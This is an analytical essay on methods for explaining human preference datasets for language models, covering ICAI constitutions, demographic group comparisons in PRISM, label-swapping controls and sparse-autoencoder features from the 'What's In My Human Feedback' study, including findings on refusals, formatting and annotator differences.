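- 30 pairs: 1.96 × √(0.25/30) = 0.179, or about 18 percentage points
- 80 pairs: 1.96 × √(0.25/80) = 0.110, or about 11 points
- the gap between the two groups: √(17.9² + 11.0²) = 21.0 points

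So a principle that is right on 60% of Group A's pairs could have a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to 78%. If it were right on 65% of Group A's pairs and 45% of Group B's, chance could still explain the whole difference. The real margins are probably wider, because the formula treats every choice as independent and some people may have contributed more than one.

All six ICAI runs used the same choices, so the variation between runs reflects only the pipeline's own randomness. It doesn't show how the results would differ with 30 choices by other people from the same region.

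But sampling error can't easily explain all the results. Group A's constitutions matched 77% of Group A's choices and 38% of Group B's, a gap of 39 points. Some of that gap comes from testing the constitutions on the pairs used to write them, but this doesn't affect the 38%, because ICAI never used Group B's pairs to write Group A's constitutions. When GPT-4o followed the principles about concision, 62% of the time it picked the response that Group B had rejected. Reversing Group A's constitutions would therefore have predicted Group B's choices about as well as Group B's own constitutions did.

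This suggests that Group B preferred the less concise response, but so did PRISM participants in general, who chose it 57% of the time in the bias study by Findeis and colleagues. The difference between 57% and 62% is well within the margin of error for 80 pairs. Findeis and colleagues also note that Group B's constitutions follow the general trend. If Group B likes detail about as much as everyone else does, that preference can't explain why it ranked Llama-2-7b lower than everyone else did.

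Group A is more interesting because its constitutions go against the trend, but this may be due more to Mistral-7b than to the people who chose it.

### A description of people or of models?

Mistral-7b wrote every chosen response in Group A's set, and Llama-2-7b wrote every rejected response in Group B's. The rule "select the response written by Mistral-7b" would be 100% accurate on Group A's set, whatever the participants liked about those responses. Any principle that picks out Mistral-7b's usual style will also score well.

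Suppose Mistral-7b writes the shorter response in 150 of 200 comparisons, and participants choose the longer response 58% of the time. Mistral-7b wins 42% of the 150 comparisons in which its response is shorter, which is 63, and 58% of the 50 in which it is longer, which is 29. The participant therefore chose the shorter response in 63 of its 92 wins, or 68%. Someone who saw only those 92 pairs would wrongly conclude that these participants prefer shorter responses.

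Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. The researcher picks cases by their outcomes and then looks for what the cases have in common, but the selection may have produced the similarity.

The same problem could explain why neither group's constitutions worked on the other group's pairs. If both models write more briefly than their rivals, the pairs that Mistral-7b won will suggest a preference for concision, and the pairs that Llama-2-7b lost will suggest a preference for detail. Each constitution will then do badly on the other set, even if the two groups have identical tastes. The 62% figure fits this explanation, because it means that GPT-4o usually picked Llama-2-7b's response when applying principles about concision. Counting the words in each model's responses would help settle this, and the PRISM data is public.

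A preference for concision explains Group A's ranking only if Mistral-7b's responses are more concise than other models' and people in Group A care about concision more than other participants do. The 30 pairs are some evidence for the first condition but almost none for the second, because they include no choices by anyone outside the group.

Even if people did prefer the shorter response, they may have liked it for being complete rather than short. PRISM's designers told the models to write about 50 words and set a hard limit on length. Responses still averaged 89 words, and some participants complained that answers stopped abruptly. A model that kept its answers short would have finished them more often.

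### The missing comparison

A control would make the same selection from people outside each group. For Group A, a researcher could take the pairs that Mistral-7b won among participants born outside Africa, draw many samples of 30, and run ICAI on each. PRISM's models received about 1,430 ratings each on average, so there should be a few hundred such wins. If most samples also produce principles about concision, those principles describe Mistral-7b. If few do, the case for a preference particular to Group A becomes much stronger. The same test for Group B would use pairs that Llama-2-7b lost among participants born elsewhere.

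Not selecting choices by model at all would be better still. PRISM participants had just over five conversations each on average, so those born in Africa made roughly 630 choices between opening responses and those born in Asia roughly 320. If a researcher tested one principle, such as "select the more concise response", on all of these choices, the margins of error would fall to about 4 points for the African-born group, 5.5 for the Asian-born group and 7 for the gap between them. The margins would again be somewhat wider in practice because each person made several choices. Mistral-7b would appear in only some of the comparisons and lose many of those, so its style could no longer be mistaken for the group's taste. The test could still mislead if the groups had asked about different things.

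### Telling the model whose choices it is reading

GPT-4o had little opportunity to use stereotypes about Africans or Asians, because it was asked only why "the annotator" selected a response. ICAI's prompts don't include that person's birthplace, although a conversation might reveal it. A researcher comparing groups may be tempted to add the birthplace because it looks like useful context.

*Machine-Assisted Topic Analysis of Large-Scale Health Experience Data*, a 2026 preprint, tests how group labels affect a language model's interpretations. The data were 2,177 answers from UK adults about what had affected their mood, habits and wellbeing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A statistical program found topics in the answers of each group, such as men and women or younger and older people. Human analysts and a language model then interpreted the topics separately. The researchers also swapped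 the labels, so that the model interpreted topics from men's answers as if women had written them, and vice versa.

Swapping the labels systematically changed the vocabulary, sentiment and emotional tone of the model's descriptions. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A language model's wording also varies when it repeats the same task, so the fair baseline is how much the descriptions differ when the labels stay the same.

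A change in tone is less serious than a change in the findings, and with the correct labels the model broadly reproduced the analysts' conclusions. Men's topics emphasised routines and coping with outside pressures, while women's focused more on connection, isolation and anxiety. But many people would expect this difference without reading the answers. If the analysts and the model share that expectation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

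Even without a label, a model's judgments of texts may be closer to one group's than to another's. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, then compared the results with ratings from a representative sample of Americans. On both tasks, the models' ratings were closer to the average ratings of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants.

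Part of that gap may be noise. The Black and Asian averages varied more, as they would if fewer people from those groups had rated each text, and a noisy average is harder for any model to match. The models are also old, and GPT-4 is the best known of them. But if the bias is real, it could create false differences between groups.

Suppose that two groups value politeness equally, and people in both choose the response they find more polite 70% of the time. The LLM annotator agrees with the first group about which response is more polite in 90% of pairs, but with the second group in only 75%. The principle "select the more polite response" will correctly predict 66% of the first group's choices (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 60% of the second's (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). A researcher would wrongly conclude that the first group cares more about politeness, when the groups differ only in how closely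 the annotator's judgments of politeness match their own.

Naming the group in the question didn't reliably help. Sun and colleagues asked, for example, how offensive a White person would find the text. With the group named, GPT-3.5 came closer to Black participants' ratings of offensiveness and GPT-4 did no better or worse, but both models got worse at predicting Black participants' ratings of politeness.

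### Blind, swapped and shuffled labels

A model's expectations can sometimes be right. *Splits! A Flexible Dataset for Evaluating a Model's Demographic Social Inference* (Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser, 2025) tests how accurate they are. The dataset contains Reddit posts on 200 everyday topics by people in six groups, including teachers, construction workers and Catholics. The researchers inferred each person's group from the forums they posted in, then checked the method against posts in which people stated who they were.

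The model is told which two groups it is comparing and given 42 of their posts on a topic, shuffled and unlabelled. It then writes a theory of how the groups differ, for example that teachers tend to photograph people, while construction workers prefer skylines and other inanimate subjects. A second model receives the theory and two new sets of three posts, and has to match each set to the group that wrote it, which random guessing would get right half the time.

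Stronger models wrote more useful theories, but even GPT-4o did only moderately well. Giving the model more than 50 posts made the results worse. Since the model isn't told who wrote what, its theory has to rely heavily on what it already associates with teachers and construction workers. The second model has similar associations, so a theory should get credit only for how much it improves the second model's guesses.

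Caplan and colleagues built this as a benchmark, but it could also serve as a control for pipelines that explain group differences. A researcher could run the same comparison under four conditions:

| Condition | Does the model see which texts belong together? | Group names it sees | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | The correct ones | The explanation to test |
| Blind | Yes | Only "Group 1" and "Group 2" | Whether the explanation depends on the names |
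| Swapped | Yes | The correct ones, exchanged | Whether the explanation follows the names or the texts |
| Shuffled | No | The correct ones | What the model would write from expectation |

If the model receives teachers' posts labelled "construction workers" and reports that construction workers photograph people, it is basing its theory about photography on the texts. If it still reports that teachers photograph people, it is relying on the group's name. If it produces the same theory from shuffled posts, the theory didn't depend on who wrote which posts, although it might still be true.

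Each condition needs several runs because some of the variation will be random. Blind labels fail when the texts reveal the group, as a prompt about fasting for Ramadan might. Caplan and colleagues chose everyday topics partly to make such clues rarer. Swapped labels can fail for a similar reason, because a capable model may detect that the texts don't fit the names.

None of these controls would have fixed the PRISM study. Its prompts were already blind, and the way the team selected the pairs could still have led them to mistake a description of two models for a description of two groups.

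### Picking the explanation that suits

Someone could easily pick an explanation from Group B's constitutions to support a prejudice, which is the misuse that Findeis and colleagues warn about. One of the three printed constitutions favours responses that mention mindfulness and emotional awareness. Anyone who knew or guessed that the participants came from Asia could quote that principle as proof of a stereotype. The same constitution favours responses that emphasise individual decision-making, which someone else could quote against the stereotype that Asians put the group first. Neither person would have much evidence, because this constitution scored lowest of the six on Group B's choices.

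Findeis and colleagues print the best, median and worst constitutions for each group, which makes this kind of selection easier to spot. Concision appears in all three of Group A's constitutions, while mindfulness appears in only one of Group B's. Readers of a paper that printed a single constitution could not see that difference or know how many others the researchers had discarded.

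## What's In My Human Feedback, which learns features before naming them

ICAI first asks a language model to guess why someone made a choice, and the rest of the pipeline can only sort those guesses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* instead starts with a small neural network that finds regular differences between responses, without using the labels that record which ones people chose. A language model then describes the differences in words, and a regression relates them to the choices. Movva and colleagues published the method in October 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR selected it for an oral presentation in 2026.

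Learning features before naming them reduces one source of error. ICAI's prompts include which response won and request a rule that would explain it, so the model may produce a justification that is plausible but wrong. The newer method gives the model two responses in random order, without showing which one won, and has it describe how they differ, so the description can't be tailored to the result.

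### Turning a pair of responses into 32 numbers

The method starts with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtract one response's list from the other's:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes much of what the responses have in common. Both of the condolences that Ana and Ben read are about grief, so the difference between the two embeddings mostly reflects religion and manner. Kostolansky embedded whole conversations, so his clusters were topics. Subtraction avoids much of that problem.

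The 1,536 differences are unreadable on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few reusable parts, called features. Here it learns 32 fixed lists, d₁ to d₃₂, and approximates every pair's difference by adding them up in different amounts (plus a constant, omitted here):

e_Δ ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The amounts, z₁ to z₃₂, are the pair's feature values. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while letting only about four of the 32 values differ from zero in an average pair. This limit, which is why the network is called "sparse", favors features that each stand for something that tends to occur as a unit. The network could otherwise spread a single difference, such as a bulleted list, over all 32 features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) had already applied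 such networks to the embeddings of single texts.

The network averages four active features per pair across each batch. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 largest values and sets the others to zero, so a pair of very different responses can have more than four active features and a pair of similar responses can have fewer.

A positive value means response A has more of the feature, a negative value means B has more, and zero means no difference. Sparse autoencoders don't usually allow negative values. When Movva and colleagues tried the usual kind, it learned many concepts twice, once for each side of the pair.

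What's In My Human Feedback trains a separate network for each dataset, always with 32 features, whereas networks for studying the insides of language models often have tens of thousands. Adding more features did not improve predictions of people's choices, and a larger share of them were redundant. But on Community Alignment, a network with 128 features learned 72 distinct features that a language model could describe, compared with 24 for the 32-feature network. The 32 features are therefore a manageable summary that will miss some real differences between responses.

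### Naming the features

To name a feature, a program picks five pairs in which the feature's value is among the top 5%, and GPT-5 describes what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. Repeating this with different pairs gives five candidate descriptions.

The program then tests each candidate description on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. GPT-5-mini judges whether the description fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. The program keeps the description with the highest fidelity, but drops the feature if even that correlation could easily be due to chance.

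On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which data vary, only 4.9 passed. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the method to study the choices of language models and found a similar gap, 18 against 4. Sparsity makes the features easier to describe.

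However, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, given 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. Mean fidelity was 0.33, including the features that failed. A description with that fidelity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its feature's values. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the LLM annotator has three possible answers and the feature can take any value.

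Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 of the features that predicted choices, and by the median rating all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful. A wrong description could also be rated highly, because the researchers were judging whether the descriptions made sense and seemed worth following up.

Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read the pairs behind them. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends unreliable features by arguing that later tests can catch the errors. That defence works if someone then tests the description itself by having people or a model apply it to new texts.

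### What a dataset can measure

The method has not yet used anyone's choices, so the features describe only how the paired responses differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which response people chose.

The preferences that can be measured in PRISM and Community Alignment are very different, even though participants in both were asked to start conversations about values. In PRISM, responses differ in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives information and another declines to answer. In Community Alignment, most responses engage with the question but differ in content. One answer to a travel question might recommend luxury hotels while another recommends cheap ones.

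This is probably because PRISM's 21 models differ in style and in their rules about refusing, while most of the responses in Community Alignment came from a single model told to express diverse values.

This limits comparisons between the two groups of annotators. Community Alignment can show that its annotators dislike responses about sustainability, but if PRISM's models rarely differed on that subject, PRISM can't show whether its participants share that dislike. Finding which preferences a dataset can measure doesn't require labels, so a researcher could check for such gaps before paying annotators.

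### From features to choices

To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. With ℓ included, β estimates how the feature is related to choices among pairs of responses with the same difference in length. Without this term, several features would probably just describe long answers in different ways.

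To make the results easier to read, the researchers also compute a win-rate change. They fit the regression again, replacing z with 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, and leaving out pairs where neither does. The win-rate change is the average difference between the two predictions:

win-rate change = average of [σ(α + β + γ·ℓ) − σ(α + γ·ℓ)]

Suppose that α = −0.385, β = 0.77, and the responses are equally long. A's chance of being chosen is σ(0.385) = 59.5% when A has the feature and σ(−0.385) = 40.5% when B has it, so the win-rate change is 19 points. Because the order of the responses is random, this means that the response with the feature wins about 59.5% of the time. Apart from the adjustment for length, the win-rate change is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1, and a feature's prevalence, the share of pairs in which it is active, corresponds to coverage.

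| Dataset | Feature | Prevalence | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31% |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly, with practical suggestions | 24% | +36% |
| Community Alignment | Uses narrative prose, not lists | 16% | −48% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34% |
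| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7% |

The figure for formatting on Chatbot Arena agrees well with ICAI, whose numbered-list principle had almost the same coverage and an accuracy of 62.3%, compared with about 59.5% in What's In My Human Feedback. Because two quite different pipelines reached nearly the same result, the preference is unlikely to be an artifact of either one.

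The two methods give conflicting results on PRISM. ICAI's numbered-list principle was 71.6% accurate there, but Movva and colleagues report a win-rate change of +5% for responses *without* lists or step-by-step instructions. Length may account for some of the gap, since lists are often long and only the newer method adjusts for length. Or GPT-5 may have described the feature incorrectly, and it responds to something other than lists. An incorrect description wouldn't change the regression result, because the regression uses only the feature's numerical value.

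Two other PRISM features have similar descriptions but opposite effects. One is a "neutral, impersonal tone" that "avoids first-person opinions", with a win-rate change of +5%. The other "avoids personal opinions" and uses "a neutral, informational tone", with a change of −8%. Only 13 of PRISM's 23 described features predict choices reliably, so the smaller effect may be chance. If both effects are real, people are responding to some difference that the descriptions don't mention.

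The win-rate changes can't be added together either, because each regression controls for length but not for the other features. On Chatbot Arena, the features for refusing a request and for cautious, noncommittal framing are both unpopular, and many of the same votes may contribute to both results. A researcher can add further controls. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds such controls to a similar pipeline, at the step that selects which features to describe.

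### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues then predict choices from all of a dataset's features together and score the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly drawn pair where people chose A than in one where they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

"What's In My Human Feedback" compares its features with the full embeddings and with a reward model trained on the same choices, which gives an idea of how much a less readable method could predict.

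| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

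Although the features reduce each embedding's 1,536 numbers to about four active ones, they achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance on average. They achieve an average of 67% of the reward model's gain, but this ranges from almost all of it on Chatbot Arena to less than half on HH-RLHF.

The preferences in HH-RLHF can be explained in words. Sharma and colleagues predicted them from 23 traits almost as well as their reward model did. Their results aren't strictly comparable with those of Movva and colleagues, because they used different pairs and a different measure. In their study, GPT-4 compared the responses on traits such as agreement with the user's beliefs, which can't be judged without the prompt, whereas the sparse autoencoder uses only the responses. When Movva and colleagues added terms to the embeddings for how each response relates to its prompt, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose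 from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

Better prediction can also make an explanation harder to read. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a network to predict GPT-5.1's choices and extracted features from inside it. These features had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for features learned from the responses alone, but at most 6 of the 32 had a description that passed the fidelity test. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model so that the model's score becomes a weighted sum of features. This explains the model's scores but not the annotators' choices.

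### Do annotators dislike sustainability?

In Community Alignment, the response that emphasizes sustainability more wins only about a third of the time. With a win-rate change of −34%, this is one of the strongest preferences in the dataset. It looks like a political attitude, and a careless reader could conclude that the annotators don't care about the environment.

Movva and colleagues doubt this, partly because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. They also read pairs with high values of the feature. In one, a user wants stylish outfit ideas for a formal event. The chosen response suggests classics such as a black tuxedo, while the rejected one says sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner asks for help building a website, and the rejected response starts with the environmental impact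 of web hosting. Even someone who cares a lot about the climate could find these rejected responses unhelpful.

The other features in Community Alignment support this reading. Annotators also tended to reject responses that emphasised technology, community, economics or spirituality, and one of the features they liked most was a direct, practical answer that avoided ethical or philosophical framing. The model, instructed to express diverse values, may have worked a theme into answers that didn't need one, so people preferred the response that stuck to the question. This is a simpler explanation than the same people being hostile to all these subjects.

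This is still an interpretation based on a few examples and a general pattern. A direct test would estimate the effect separately for prompts related and unrelated to the environment. If irrelevance is the reason, the dislike should shrink or reverse when someone asks how to cut household waste. The size of the effect also varies with annotators' politics, so attitudes may play a part.

Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty, probably because they wanted an answer, but a model trained on their choices might learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

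### The same feature in different datasets

Since each dataset has its own sparse autoencoder, a feature in one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general descriptions. GPT-5-mini applied each one to 10,000 random pairs per dataset, and the researchers computed win-rate changes from its judgements. This also removes the uncertainty about what a feature's value represents, because the regression now uses the description itself.

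Several preferences changed direction between datasets, generally with Reddit and Chatbot Arena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect measured in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that focused on harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

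Developers often train on several datasets at once, and these results suggest that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably. That conclusion doesn't depend on why the datasets differ.

It is much riskier to conclude that the people have different tastes. The Reddit data consists of comments people wrote for one another on public forums, with votes standing in for choices. A joke that gets upvotes there might annoy the same voter if a chatbot made it in reply to a request for help. PRISM encouraged conversations about subjects like abortion and religion, where an informal tone can easily sound dismissive. The instructions also differed. In one part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful response, and the dataset labels the other one as chosen. That helps explain why responses that complied with violent or illegal requests tended to lose there,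 while Chatbot Arena's visitors, who had no such instruction, tended to reject refusals.

The models that wrote the responses may differ too. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studied which properties of a pair affect whether a reward model predicts the choice correctly. In PRISM, the property with the strongest effect was which models had written the responses. A preference about tone in PRISM could therefore be partly a preference for particular models that share that tone, as with Mistral-7b's concise answers. This can't happen in the part of Community Alignment that the paper studied, because a single model wrote all the responses to each prompt.

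*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that findings about human preferences often depend on a dataset's queries and annotators. They also depend on which conversations the researchers keep. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations and most questions with an objectively correct answer. In Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries, the language filter excludes everything written in French, Italian or Portuguese.

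### Flipping a thousand votes

The strongest effect on Chatbot Arena is that visitors dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where the refusal feature had its largest values, one model had usually refused a request for sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe content, while the other had written it. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the model that complied.

To test how these votes affect a reward model, the researchers flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature, so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the altered data, then tested both on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Flipping the labels raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would get 25%. Performance on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not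 change measurably.

The original reward model did far worse than chance, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe response. The researchers changed 1,000 labels, which removed much of that tendency. Unlike the regressions, this was an experiment, and it is good evidence that the votes identified using the feature helped cause the tendency.

But the experiment tests how labels affect a reward model and doesn't show how the responses affected the voters. Some voters may have wanted the content, while others may have been testing the models' limits or may vote for any answer over none. Responses avoiding sexual content still lost votes when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused can't be the whole explanation. The votes come from people who had sent a request that a model might refuse and had a personal interest in getting an answer,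 so they don't represent visitors in general.

Altering the labels also replaces the voters' preferences with a developer's decision about what the reward model should learn, though that decision may be a good one.

Flipping the same labels moved 16 of the 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that gains 112 points should win 66% of the time against a previously equal opponent. Some of the gap between models on the original leaderboard therefore reflects how often they refuse, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference in ability.

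### More preferences than ICAI?

Movva and colleagues compared their method with ICAI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each method per dataset. They entered each method's ten into a regression that controlled for length, and counted how many still predicted choices. Of their method's 50 features, 43 did, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When they entered both methods' features and principles into one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

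This test rewards lists whose items don't overlap, since two versions of the same principle explain the same choices. Avoiding overlap is a reasonable goal for an explanation, but ICAI was built to reproduce choices with a short constitution, which the test doesn't measure. The comparison also gives the newer method an advantage. Its features enter the regression as numerical values, which may predict choices through something the descriptions omit, while ICAI's principles enter as an LLM annotator's judgements of the written rules. Having the LLM annotator apply both sets of descriptions would be fairer.

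The result was different on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. Each method had eight significant results when tested separately, but ICAI led by eight to four when they were tested together. ICAI's principles were generally broader, such as answering the question directly and specifically. It did not find the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment or the preference for unsafe responses on Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other, since many of ICAI's broad principles remained significant alongside the learned features.

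### Finding the same features again

If the features describe the data, a second run should find roughly the same ones. Movva and colleagues checked this on HH-RLHF by changing the embedding model and, separately, the random starting point of the training. They matched each feature to the most similar description in the new run and judged the pairs to be very similar. Most of the examples they print support this, but one pairs withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information", which could also describe a short answer to a harmless question.

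Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method for PRISM and Community Alignment with a different embedding model. They found the published features hard to replicate with any embedding model or settings they tried, and many of the features in their version had nearly identical descriptions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the more general point that sparse autoencoders can perform equally well without learning the same features.

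Verhoeven and colleagues got more distinct features by also training the network to predict how well reward models had learned each pair. For Community Alignment, this version again found features for prose instead of lists and for an emphasis on sustainability, so those two differences are probably real properties of the responses. A feature that has appeared in only one run deserves less confidence, even if its description passed the fidelity test.

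## Which preferences differ between individuals and demographic groups

The win-rate changes in What's In My Human Feedback are averages over everyone who labelled a dataset, so even when a change is large, a minority may have the opposite preference. Finding such a minority requires many choices from each person, so Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset with many annotators who each rated a lot of conversations.

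### A slope for each annotator

Movva and colleagues call a preference subjective if its strength varies from one annotator to another. They measure this by giving every annotator their own slope for a feature:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βᵢ·z + γ·ℓ), where βᵢ ~ N(β, τ²)

As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. The slope βᵢ measures how strongly annotator i responds to the feature. The slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, all annotators respond to the feature equally strongly.

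The spread of the estimated slopes would overstate τ, because a slope estimated from a limited number of choices is partly noise. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, τ would be about √(0.50² − 0.27²) = 0.42. Movva and colleagues take a similar but more careful approach, fitting a separate regression for each annotator and then combining the results with statistical methods for pooling many small studies.

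The table shows the five features with the largest τ and, in the last row, one of the features with the smallest. The last column follows from the other two, because the share of a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ that lies on the opposite side of zero from β is Φ(−|β|/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Feature | Mean slope β | τ | Share of annotators who go against the average |
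|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not a bulleted list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical answer without ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Focuses on emotions and empathy | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

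Prose has by far the largest τ. Movva and colleagues report that 18% of annotators prefer prose. That share would imply a mean slope of −0.38, which differs slightly from the value in the table, probably because of rounding.

A large minority doesn't necessarily mean much disagreement. For the emotions feature, 40% of annotators go against the average, but only because the average is almost zero. Nearly everyone's slope is tiny, so the feature hardly affects anyone's choices. For the prose feature, the minority is smaller, but the differences between annotators are large enough to notice.

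Converting the slopes into choices shows how large the differences between annotators are. The feature is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across all pairs, but it is active in only 16% of them, so its typical size when active is about 1/√0.16 = 2.5. At that size, an average annotator chooses the prose response about σ(−0.37 × 2.5) = 28% of the time, close to the 26% implied by the win-rate change of −48%. An annotator one standard deviation more favourable to prose chooses it 53% of the time, and one who is one standard deviation less favourable chooses it 12% of the time.

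To check that τ is stable, the team split the annotators with at least 200 labels in half and estimated τ in each half. Across 31 features, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, so the same features tend to divide different sets of people. The 18% is less certain because it was calculated by assuming that the slopes form a bell curve, not by counting people. If most annotators mildly disliked prose and a few loved it, the minority could be much smaller than 18% with the same mean and τ.

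### Personalising style but not politics

A developer could use these differences to give each user the format they like. Movva and colleagues tested this by first fitting shared slopes on the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then estimated a personal slope for prose from between 1 and 16 conversations, keeping the other slopes at their shared values. They tested the predictions on that annotator's remaining conversations.

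The estimate of a user's personal slope starts at the average and moves only as far as the evidence justifies. If a user's first few conversations suggest a slope of +0.50 with a standard error of 0.42, the estimate ends up halfway between +0.50 and the average of −0.37, at about +0.07, because the standard error equals τ. The system would treat this user as nearly indifferent until it had seen more choices.

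With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%, or roughly 0.01. This gain is small, but a single feature that is inactive in 84% of pairs can't add much more. The choice of conversations also mattered because the feature is so often inactive. Sixteen random pairs would include only two or three where it was active, so picking conversations with large values of the feature gave the same benefit with fewer conversations.

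Movva and colleagues argue for personalising features such as formatting, but not political or value-laden ones. People differ a lot in the formatting they like, and catering to those differences carries little risk, whereas matching a user's politics could put them in an echo chamber. A black-box system that personalised everything might predict choices better, but it would be hard to see what it had adapted to.

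Style and politics aren't always easy to separate, though. The third feature in the table is described as a preference for practical answers that avoid ethical and systemic critique. Many users would like more practical answers, but if the feature is turned up for someone who asks about housing costs, the answer might leave out a political argument they would have wanted to hear. A developer also has to trust the description, because personalising a feature changes everything it responds to, including anything the description omits.

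### Demographic groups in Community Alignment

To test for group differences, Movva and colleagues compare the ordinary regression with one that gives each group an offset δ:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + (β + δ_g)·z + γ·ℓ)

Here g is the annotator's group. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the offsets improve the fit by more than chance would. Across five groupings, 17 differences were significant on this test.

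| Grouping | Features whose effect varies, with p-values |
|---|---|
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections (1.4 × 10⁻¹³), sustainability (3.3 × 10⁻⁷), community (2.0 × 10⁻⁴), technology (4.5 × 10⁻⁴), food (1.5 × 10⁻³) |
| Country | Drafts without a template (1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰), traditional and cautious choices (2.8 × 10⁻⁶), gradual preparation (3.4 × 10⁻⁵), sustainability (4.7 × 10⁻⁴), technology (1.3 × 10⁻³) |
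| Education | Prose, not lists (1.1 × 10⁻⁸), direct practical answers (2.6 × 10⁻⁶), cultural or spiritual reflections (8.1 × 10⁻⁵), technology (7.2 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Gender | Prose, not lists (5.1 × 10⁻⁶), well-being and relaxation (3.9 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Age | Prose, not lists (1.8 × 10⁻⁷) |

The published results include p-values but not effect sizes or the direction of the differences. For example, they show that men and women respond differently to prose, but not which group likes it more.

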